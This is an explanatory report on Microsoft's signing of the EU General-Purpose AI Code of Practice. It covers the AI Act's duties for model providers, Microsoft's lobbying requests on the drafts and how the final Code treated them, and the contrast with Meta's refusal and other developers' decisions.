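# Microsoft's signing of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

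## What the Code asks of a company and what signing changes

In July 2025 Microsoft signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary European Union rulebook for companies that develop AI models. Meta refused to sign it.

The law behind the Code, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), still binds both companies. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act states the duties of model developers in fairly abstract terms. For example, it requires them to have a copyright policy but does not spell out what the policy should contain. The Code supplies this detail, and a company that follows it can point to it when it has to show compliance to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

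### Whom the AI Act covers

The Act, as printed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. Its provider is the company that develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A company that gives the model away for free is still its provider under the wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*.

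According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, a company that builds a model into its own product also places the model on the market, even if it doesn't sell the model separately. The exception applies only if the company uses the model solely for internal processes that are not essential to what it sells, the model does not affect people's rights, and it does not pose systemic risk.

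Microsoft trains some models itself and builds many products on OpenAI's. When a product is built on another company's model, the upstream developer generally keeps the duties for the model unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that modifies another firm's model can become a provider itself, but the Commission's guidelines presume this only when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computing power than that.

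Computing power also helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. This is a low threshold, and PPC Land reports that it is exceeded by some of the guidelines' worked examples, which are models of 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters.

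Every provider above that line has four duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights reservations, which are copyright holders' machine-readable refusals to have their work mined for training;
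- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, following an AI Office template.

Providers that release a model under a free and open licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from the first two duties but not the last two. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes this risk once training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold. The provider must then notify the Commission and meet the extra duties of Article 55, which are to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the risks as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

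It is unsettled how many companies fall into this second tier. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed five to fifteen providers, but warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or add capability-based criteria. The Commission has since put the threshold under review.

### The three chapters

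Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) over nine contested months, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has one chapter on transparency and one on copyright, both for all providers, and a much more demanding one on safety and security for providers of systemic-risk models.

The transparency chapter centres on the Model Documentation Form, a single template for the facts that the Act's annexes require. A label on each item shows whether it is meant for companies building on the model, the AI Office or national authorities. Signatories keep the form up to date and retain old versions until ten years after the model's release. If a company building on the model needs further information, the signatory has 14 days to supply it, barring exceptional circumstances.

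Regulators do not receive the form automatically. The AI Office has to request specific items, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing any of the form, so an outsider cannot tell from a company's website whether it is complying with most of this chapter.

Under the copyright chapter, a signatory writes its copyright policy in one document and assigns people to carry it out. Its web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training data, must not get around paywalls or other technical barriers. They must skip sites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale copyright infringers. They must also obey robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what crawlers should skip. The same applies to other machine-readable opt-outs that standards bodies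 have adopted or that rights holders and developers have broadly agreed on.

These rules apply only to crawlers that the signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. If a third party scraped the data and the signatory used it later, the chapter adds no obligations beyond those in copyright law.

A publisher may fear that if it refuses to let its content be used for AI training, it will lose its place in search results. The Code "encourages" companies with a search engine to prevent this, which affects Microsoft more than most because it owns Bing. This wording is weaker than the Code's language on robots.txt, which signatories "commit" to follow.

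Signatories also commit to technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training content, and to banning infringing uses in their terms of service. They name a contact for rights holders and accept complaints electronically. They must handle complaints diligently and "within a reasonable time", with no fixed deadline, but may disregard manifestly unfounded ones. The chapter states that adherence does not amount to compliance with copyright law, so a signatory that has kept every commitment may still have trained its model unlawfully, and a rights holder can still sue it.

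The safety and security chapter has ten commitments, which cover a model from development through release. The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and limit systemic risks, and notifies the AI Office of it. For each model, it then identifies the risks and develops scenarios for how each could occur. It analyses every risk by gathering general information, evaluating the model, modelling and estimating the risk, and monitoring the model once it is on the market.

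The company then compares the results with its acceptance criteria and decides whether to go ahead with development, release or use. It sets those criteria itself, so the most important judgement in the chapter is left to the party that wants to release the model. The check on this is disclosure to the regulator. Before release, the company must prepare a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, covering the model, the risk assessment and the measures taken, and must keep it current afterwards.

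The company also has to take safety measures and guard the model against theft and unauthorised access. It may skip the security measures for a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download. After release, it must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The remaining commitments cover internal responsibility and record-keeping, including publishing summaries of the framework and model reports "as necessary".

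### What a signature does

Someone senior enough to bind the company, such as an executive, must sign the form. But signatories only "signal their intent to adhere" to the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

The Code's legal weight comes from Article 53(4) of the Act, which lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. Meeting a harmonised standard gives a company a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming it complies, but following the Code does not. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms this, describing such codes as having "limited legal effect". According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state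 representatives, have judged the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance. Whether a given company has complied remains an open question.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the advantages of signing, which are mostly practical. The Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, which gives them a known list to work through. If a signatory has not carried out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office will treat it as acting in good faith and work with it. The Commission gives the example of cybersecurity measures, which take time to build, but does not specify how long this leniency lasts.

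A company that refuses to sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models throughout their lifecycle, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies.

A company can also sign only some chapters, but it forfeits the benefit of signing for any chapter it leaves out. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright some other way. A provider that has no systemic-risk model and no plans for one can still sign the safety and security chapter if it specifies which of its models the chapter will cover. A full signature therefore doesn't prove that a company has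 a systemic-risk model.

A signatory may withdraw at any time. A signature does not carry over to later versions of the Code. The AI Office will review the text at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any update.

The Act, not the Code, requires a public summary of training data, though news coverage often mistakenly lists it among the things signatories agree to. The summary is the fourth duty in Article 53 and applies to every provider, so Meta must publish one just as Microsoft must. The Commission calls its template for the summary mandatory and the Code voluntary. The Code's copyright chapter mentions the summary only as a separate, complementary obligation.

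The Commission lists 21 full signatories to the general-purpose code. The roughly 180 signatories that Xinhua reported in July 2026 signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

### Dates, powers and fines

The duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111(3), providers of models on the market before that day have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026.

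The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not change those three dates. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, but left the provisions on general-purpose AI models alone. The law firm Steptoe reaches the same conclusion about the model provisions in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

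Two of its changes matter here. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code through an implementing act, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The AI Office also became the sole supervisor of most AI products built on a model from the same corporate group. It would normally supervise a Microsoft assistant running on a Microsoft model, but national authorities would normally supervise one running on an outside developer's model, unless that assistant is part of a very large platform or search engine.

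高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines since August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) allows the Commission, when evaluating a model, to ask for source code, model weights and any level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

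Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million; for a company with a turnover of €200 billion, the maximum would be €6 billion. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, and for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. When setting the amount, it must take into account commitments made in codes of practice. Article 101 does not specify how, so a signatory might get a smaller fine for having made commitments or a larger one for having broken them.

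All these powers apply whether or not a company signs. The practical consequences of refusing depend on how many extra requests the AI Office can handle, and its capacity is limited. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 staff. A year earlier, the experts behind the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit alone.

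## What Microsoft asked for while the Code was being written

Thirteen experts drafted the Code as its chairs and vice-chairs. The AI Office chose them for their expertise, independence and lack of financial interests. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. According to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, including model developers, academics, safety experts, civil society groups and member state representatives.

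The experts published three drafts, on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. In their opening statement to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they counted 427 submissions to a first consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final text, which the Commission missed by more than two months.

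The drafts became simpler over time. The second draft contained preliminary examples of key performance indicators, which are used to check whether a company keeps a commitment (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*). The third draft dropped them. It had sixteen commitments for providers of systemic-risk models, and the final Code has ten. But Kutterer and Karathanasis wrote in March 2025, in *The AI Act's GPAI Code Hidden Policy Choices*, that conflicting interests and growing political pressure were overshadowing the debate.

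### Microsoft's papers to the German government

Some of what Microsoft wanted is on public record because of a German transparency rule. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, keeps a register in which lobbyists list the papers they send to the government. Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, has an entry there on the AI Act, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024). It lists six papers from the drafting period, all addressed to the economics ministry:

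- 13 December 2024: four pages
- 10 February 2025: one paper of ten pages and one of two
- 8 April 2025: five pages
- 6 June 2025: eight pages
- 23 June 2025: three pages

The two-page February paper responds to the second draft of the Code, and the April paper responds to the third. Neither paper lists an author, so the attribution to Microsoft is based on the register.

A German ministry was a sensible place to send complaints, even though it had no vote on the wording, because the chairs met member-state representatives from the AI Board during the drafting and the Board later had to help judge whether the Code was adequate. The period for written comments on the third draft had already closed on 30 March, nine days before Microsoft sent its April paper.

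Microsoft's tone softened between the two papers. In February, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* called for "substantial revisions". In April, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* welcomed several improvements, including a transparency section closer to the Act, and asked for "targeted but critical improvements". Microsoft supported having a Code in both papers, but complained that the drafts went further than the law and took up staff time that could go to more useful safety work.

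### Documentation and copyright

Several of Microsoft's April requests concern the Model Documentation Form. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) included a draft of the form, on which providers would report the size of their training, testing and validation data to two significant figures, for example 1.5 × 10^13 tokens (small pieces of text). Microsoft wanted to give a range instead. It also wanted to drop the description of the methods and models used to create synthetic data, which is data that a provider generates rather than collects.

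The draft also asked providers of systemic-risk models to specify where their architecture departs from standard designs. Microsoft proposed that they instead describe how their architectural choices affect the model's behaviour or capabilities. For all three requests, Microsoft argued that the items went beyond the Act or risked exposing trade secrets, with no clear benefit to regulators.

Inference compute is the computing power a finished model uses when it runs. The draft form included a field for a benchmark figure, such as the operations needed to generate 100,000 tokens. In February, Microsoft objected that people could misinterpret the numbers because there was no standard way to track and report them. In April, it argued that the Act covers only the compute used to develop a model.

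Microsoft also objected to describing how it deals with harmful content and personal data in training material. The Act requires methods to detect "unsuitability" of data sources, which Microsoft considered a narrower requirement. It wanted to limit the item to cases, such as child sexual abuse material, where detection is technically feasible and the law is clearer.

On copyright, Microsoft's February paper asked the drafters to delete two measures that, according to Microsoft, would reverse the burden of proof by making providers prove their compliance proactively. The April paper has only one, ambiguous sentence on the subject. In it, Microsoft asked the drafters to revise the rules on rights reservations by "removing limitations on how the opt-out can be expressed", and mentioned robots.txt and future standards without making clear how they fit in. Read literally, this would let rights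 holders opt out in any form, but Microsoft may have meant the reverse, that crawlers should only have to obey robots.txt and recognised standards. The second reading would suit a company that runs crawlers, and it would fit the paper's general complaint that the industry was not yet ready to implement some provisions.

The final Code limits the crawler commitment to robots.txt and other recognised protocols, but rights holders keep their legal right to reserve their works "in any appropriate manner". It is unclear which of the two Microsoft wanted, so it is also unclear whether the Code met its request.

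### Testing, risks and incidents

The longest part of the April paper deals with systemic-risk models. Microsoft's main request was to make assessment by outside experts optional. It pointed to Recital 114 of the Act, which lets providers choose internal or external testing as appropriate. It also argued that the science of evaluating models is young, that there are few qualified outsiders, and that nobody has settled how to tell whether an external test is valid. Microsoft would have encouraged external assessment before release only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and the provider could find qualified assessors.

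The practical argument is somewhat persuasive, but the second condition would have exempted the companies with the largest in-house teams. Since these companies also set their own risk criteria, outside testing is one of the few checks on their judgement.

Microsoft had a better case against the "model-specific adequacy assessment". A provider would have had to send the AI Office capability forecasts, potential risks and mitigation plans four weeks after notifying it of a systemic-risk model. Microsoft argued that in most cases the provider would not have finished training the model by then, or run the later evaluations that give a clearer picture of the risks. The AI Office would therefore receive a premature and possibly misleading document, followed by a fuller model report at release.

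The draft required every provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to assess a list of systemic risks that included harmful manipulation. Microsoft wanted to move harmful manipulation to an appendix of factors to consider. It argued that manipulation depends heavily on the product built around a model, so it is hard to measure in the model alone, and that Article 5 of the Act already prohibits manipulative techniques in AI systems. Microsoft made the same distinction between model and system in several other places, for example when it asked the drafters not to make model providers monitor deployed products.

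The last of Microsoft's main requests was to exclude near misses, which the final Code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Microsoft wanted reporting duties to cover only confirmed serious incidents. It argued that the Act goes no further, that the scope of "near miss" was unclear, and that companies need their limited resources to respond to real incidents.

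### What the final Code did with the requests

The table compares seven of the April requests with the third draft and the final text. For the four safety requests, it uses Microsoft's description of the third draft.

| Microsoft's request | Third draft | Final Code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges instead of exact data counts | Two significant figures | Two significant figures for the AI Office, one for national authorities | Partly met |
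| No description of how synthetic data is made | Description of methods and models | Same | Refused |
| No reporting of inference compute | Benchmark figure | Same | Refused |
| Optional external assessment | Mandatory before and after release | Mandatory before release, with two exceptions; free access for outside evaluators after most releases | Refused |
| No model-specific adequacy assessment | Due four weeks after notification | No such assessment | Met |
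| Harmful manipulation off the list of systemic risks | On the list | Still on the list | Refused |
| No reporting of near misses | Duty to track, document and report them | No separate duty, but incident reports may have to include them | Partly met |

Under the final *Model Documentation Form*, the AI Office can request the precise data count, national authorities can request only a rounded one, and companies building on the model get neither. Microsoft therefore got some protection against wider circulation of its figures, but none against the AI Office, which can fine it.

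Microsoft may have overlooked a legal basis for including inference compute. The final transparency chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) lists the figure under energy consumption "during training and inference", which suggests that the drafters treated it as part of the Act's rules on energy, not its rules on training compute.

Microsoft's most important unsuccessful request concerned external assessment, though the final *Code of Practice* has two exceptions that resemble two of Microsoft's three conditions. A provider doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already met the Code's conditions. It also doesn't need them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when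 deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A strong in-house team does not exempt a provider from external assessment.

Part of the four-week deadline remains. A provider must finalise its Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. But the framework covers the company's general approach, so finalising it doesn't require the provider to assess a partly trained model.

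Near misses also remain in the Code in a weaker form. If a provider detects a pattern of near misses that it can reasonably connect to a serious incident, it includes the pattern in its incident report. Near misses can also be grounds for reassessing the framework or updating a model report, so a provider that wants to follow the Code will still have to track them.

Smaller requests had mixed results too. The final documentation form no longer includes an item on where an architecture departs from standard designs, but the AI Office can still request a detailed description of the architecture under the safety chapter. The item on personal data had covered its "prevalence" in the training data, and now covers data sources whose personal data would lead to unlawful processing. Microsoft had objected to requiring credentials such as a PhD for internal evaluators. The final text describes its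 list of qualifications as "indicative" and allows equivalent research or engineering experience.

In February, Microsoft objected to committing a fixed percentage of engineering hours. The final Code has no such requirement and asks for "appropriate" resources instead. Microsoft had also opposed reports on adherence and adequacy every six months. The framework assessment is now normally annual, but providers must still update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

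### Whether Microsoft caused the changes

A change that matches a request does not show that Microsoft caused it, because other companies and trade bodies were asking for much the same. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the Bundestag register but not in Microsoft's entry, also proposed using bands instead of precise counts and limiting the list of risks to those that providers can mitigate in the model itself, and it opposed mandatory third-party risk assessments. Twelve digital trade associations complained in an open letter that the third draft's reporting obligations were too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden that Code of Practice*.

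The chairs had already made streamlining a priority for the third draft and promised more improvements in the last round, so the drop from sixteen commitments to ten might have happened without any letter from Microsoft. They also published no further draft between March and July, which makes it hard to trace a change to a particular comment.

Other organisations pushed in the opposite direction from Microsoft. Börsenverein (2025), the German book trade association, objected that the third draft settled open copyright questions to the disadvantage of authors. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary from the company that runs a large platform for sharing AI models, criticised the draft for weakening transparency requirements overall, while Microsoft wanted to weaken some of them further. But Hugging Face also objected to two of the categories of systemic risk, so the disagreement over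 the draft was not simply between industry and its critics.

### The dispute over access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, published a report accusing major technology companies, particularly American ones, of lobbying the Commission to water down the Code. In the report, which Agence Europe covered in *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*, they concluded that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process".

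The official account of the process supports part of this. The chairs listed workshops for model providers among the key features of the drafting. When the third draft came out and the last drafting round began, the European Commission promised dedicated workshops to providers and member-state representatives in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. It said only that the chairs "plan to invite" civil society and companies that build on others' models to additional workshops.

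The chairs presented the process as open and independent, citing the hundreds of participants from industry, academia and civil society, the written surveys and their own lack of financial interests. They also said they wanted to share their work as early as possible. The provider workshops had a practical justification too, because companies can refuse to sign a voluntary code and know best which measures they can carry out. But none of this shows that access was equal, since a civil society group could answer the same survey as Microsoft and still have less opportunity to argue its case in person.

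Four of Microsoft's seven requests were refused, which suggests that Microsoft, at least, could not dictate the text. But this is weak evidence against the two groups' complaint about advantages from early on, because the comparison starts with the third draft. By April the performance indicators were gone and Microsoft was already asking for less than in February. If industry won its largest concessions in the first two rounds, the table would not show them.

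Trade associations were fairly satisfied with the final Code. In its press release *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), the German digital industry association Bitkom described it as simpler than the first drafts and closer to the wording of the law, but still warned of bureaucracy and difficult risk assessments. BSA (2025), a software trade association that represents Microsoft, welcomed the added flexibility and the protection of trade secrets but objected to the timetable for implementing the commitments.

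## The decisions of July 2025: Microsoft, Meta and the other developers

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, giving developers three weeks to decide whether to sign. A week later the AI Office invited companies to sign and promised to list the signatories on 1 August, the day before the duties for model providers began. According to Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, companies with a model already on the market had to sign before 1 August, while others could join later. That deadline probably explains why Google, Microsoft and xAI announced their decisions on 30 and 31 July.

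The final text had critics on both sides. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, still found it too prescriptive and beyond the Act's scope. Several members of the European Parliament thought it too weak, objecting to late cuts to public transparency and to softer rules on risk assessment. They also complained that the Commission had not consulted Parliament on the changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft.

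The French developer Mistral committed first. OpenAI followed on 11 July, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Most other large developers waited.

### 18 July: Microsoft leans towards signing and Meta refuses

On 18 July Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters: "I think it's likely we will sign. We need to read the documents." He said Microsoft wanted to find a way to be supportive and welcomed "the direct engagement by the AI Office with industry" (Foo, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*).

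Smith did not say which documents. The Code had been public for eight days, but the Commission published its guidelines for model providers on the day of the interview, so Microsoft may have had new material to read.

Some critics most disliked the part of the process that Smith welcomed, its engagement with companies. Three weeks earlier, Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati had accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). Smith's remark suggests that Microsoft valued its contact with the AI Office, but it does not suggest that the company saw the text early.

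Some headlines reported Microsoft's likely signing as a decision already made. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft signs up for European Union's AI code of conduct* (2025) appeared on 24 July, a week before Microsoft confirmed anything, and the article itself said only that Microsoft was likely to take part.

Also on 18 July, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn that Meta had carefully reviewed the Code and would not sign it. He wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers, and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The text of the post published by TheFly does not name any specific provision.

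Kaplan also cited a group of large European businesses that had written to the Commission earlier that month asking it to "stop the clock". He wrote that he shared their concern that overreach would "throttle" the development and deployment of the most advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. Reports of the post gave the number of businesses as 44 or 45, while *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) counted 46 chief executives behind the letter, dated 3 July. The executives wanted a two-year pause because they found the rules complex and feared for Europe's competitiveness, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

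The letter is weak support for refusing to sign, because a company can want the law delayed and still sign a code that helps it comply in the meantime. Refusing the Code also gave Meta no extra time, since the Commission had ruled out a delay two weeks before Kaplan's post. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 4 July there would be "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

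### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

Kaplan's claim of overreach is strongest on outside testing. The safety chapter normally requires such testing before release, but the Act lets the provider decide whether to use it. Microsoft had made the same objection in April.

The copyright chapter's rule against crawling piracy sites is more specific than anything in the Act, but a company whose crawlers collected books from such a site would struggle to show that its copyright policy worked. The duty to name a contact and handle complaints from rights holders is harder to derive from the Act. The Computer & Communications Industry Association specifically said that this duty and the opt-out rules had become worse in the final version.

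Officially, the Code is guidance for meeting existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens", in the wording quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss. This is formally true because nobody has to sign. But *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (MLex, 2025) reports that the Commission also said the Code would be the benchmark for showing compliance. If the AI Office measures every company against the Code, a commitment that exceeds the Act can put pressure on companies that never accepted it. Kaplan therefore reasonably complained about parts of the text, though refusing to sign does not remove the benchmark.

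Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty has some basis too, because a signatory that follows the copyright chapter can still lose in court. The members of Parliament who criticised the final text also wrote about legal uncertainty, but for the opposite reason: they thought the Code narrowed the Act.

None of this explains why Meta refused all three chapters. The Commission had already clarified that a company could opt out of individual chapters, so Meta could have signed the transparency chapter and rejected those on safety and copyright.

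### The last ten days of July

Anthropic announced on 21 July that it intended to sign, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its statement was the most favourable from any large American developer. Anthropic wrote that the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and that the frameworks the Code requires build on the company's own safety policy. It mainly asked for flexibility, because the industry is still working out how to assess the risks the Code lists.

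OpenAI had also pointed to safety documents it already published. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving the current version of the Code, and asked for compliance to be as simple as possible for start-ups. Much of the announcement was about a campaign to build data centres and win government partnerships in Europe.

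Google said on 30 July that it would sign the code and raised objections similar to Meta's. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, conceded that the final version was better than the first. But in Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, he warned that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could harm Europe's competitiveness. According to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025), Google signed the code in full.

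Microsoft confirmed its decision the next morning in a LinkedIn post by Nanna-Louise Linde, its vice president for European government affairs. MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported it at 07:53 GMT. Linde, quoted by CIO Dive (2025), said Microsoft wanted to build further trust in its AI models, support the European AI ecosystem and demonstrate its "long-standing compliance with EU law", but she also called the AI Act "a complex regulation that would benefit from simplification".

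All three reasons are about Microsoft's standing in Europe. Linde did not say that the Code would make any model safer, or that Microsoft agreed with particular commitments. Her reservation is about the Act, not the Code, so it doesn't show whether Microsoft still held the objections it had sent to the German government that spring. The claim of long-standing compliance is Microsoft's own. Two months earlier, Linde had written on Microsoft's blog about commitments the company was offering to settle the Commission's competition concerns over Teams, its workplace chat and video product.

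xAI announced its decision later on 31 July and took only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions an overreach, as Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, reported. xAI therefore shared much of Meta's view of the Code but accepted its most demanding chapter.

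| Developer | Announcement | Chapters signed | Main reservation stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | By 11 July | All | None reported |
| OpenAI | 11 July | All | AI Board must approve the text; compliance should be simpler for start-ups |
| Meta | 18 July | None | Legal uncertainty; measures beyond the Act |
| Anthropic | 21 July | All | Rules need to stay flexible |
| Google | 30 July | All | Copyright, slower approvals, trade secrets |
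| Microsoft | 31 July | All | The Act needs simplifying |
| xAI | 31 July | Safety and security | Harm to innovation; copyright overreach |
| Amazon | On the list of 1 August | All | None reported |

### Smith's other remarks on regulation

Smith said little else in public about the Code. Microsoft's blog lists three posts on Europe under his name between April and July 2025, including one from three days after the Reuters interview. None of the three has the Code in its title.

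Smith was more forthcoming about European law in general. In Brussels on 30 April 2025, he said that "business needs to be a bridge across the Atlantic", according to AFP's *EU rules against U.S. Big Tech have offended Trump* (2025). He also said that Microsoft understood that European laws applied to its business in Europe. Profit's *Microsoft's President emphasizes compliance with European tech regulations* described this as distancing the company from White House criticism of EU enforcement. TelecomLive's *Microsoft President Brad Smith on European laws* quoted him as saying that Microsoft had complied even after losing in European courts.

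In 2026 Smith discussed American and global rules. In July he complained that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, 2026). "Without rules, businesses can't plan," he said in the same interview (The Next Web, *Microsoft's Brad Smith*, 2026). This is consistent with a company preferring a known list of commitments to arguing its case from scratch, but Smith was not talking about the Code, and he made the remark a year after Microsoft's decision.

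In October 2026, Microsoft president Brad Smith told the BBC that a washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI, and he called for global standards (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*). He proposed an emergency brake and incident reports, among other measures (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*). The AI Act already requires incident reports for systemic-risk models, though Microsoft had wanted the Code to exclude near misses from those reports.

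### The first list and the objections from Washington

On 1 August the Commission confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool and published the first signatories (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). It named 26 full signatories and listed xAI separately. The 26 included Microsoft, Amazon, Google, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic; European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha; and organisations hardly known as model developers, such as Lawise, Cyber Institute and AI Alignment Solutions. The signing form was also open to "potential future" providers, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the industry had signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, were not on the list.

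The US government had opposed the Code for months. In April, its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission about the Code and the AI Act and called the Code excessively burdensome, according to The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025).

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, went further on 30 July, the day before Microsoft's announcement. He told an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank, that the Europeans had American companies "over the barrel of a gun" (transcript, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). He argued that the companies wanted access to a large market and would face the much more stringent AI Act if they did not sign.

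Kratsios was right about the market but misdescribed the choice, because the Act binds signatories too. The prospect of fewer questions from the AI Office is a real incentive, but Meta sells in the same market and refused to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'* that a former EU policymaker strongly rebutted Kratsios's claim that the Code was a last-minute fix for an inadequate law.

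Chatham House gave a milder version of the same explanation, saying that many companies, despite their protests, preferred signing to risking non-compliance or damage to their reputation.

### Why Microsoft and Meta chose differently

Neither Linde's post nor Kaplan's sets out the business reasoning behind the decision, so any explanation of the split is partly inference.

Microsoft's customers are one likely reason it signed. Microsoft sells software and cloud services to companies and governments, many of which have to follow EU rules themselves, while Meta earns most of its money from advertising. Linde listed trust in Microsoft's models first among her reasons, and Amazon, IBM and ServiceNow, which also sell to businesses, signed too. But Microsoft has not said that any customer asked it to sign, so this explanation remains a guess, though a good one.

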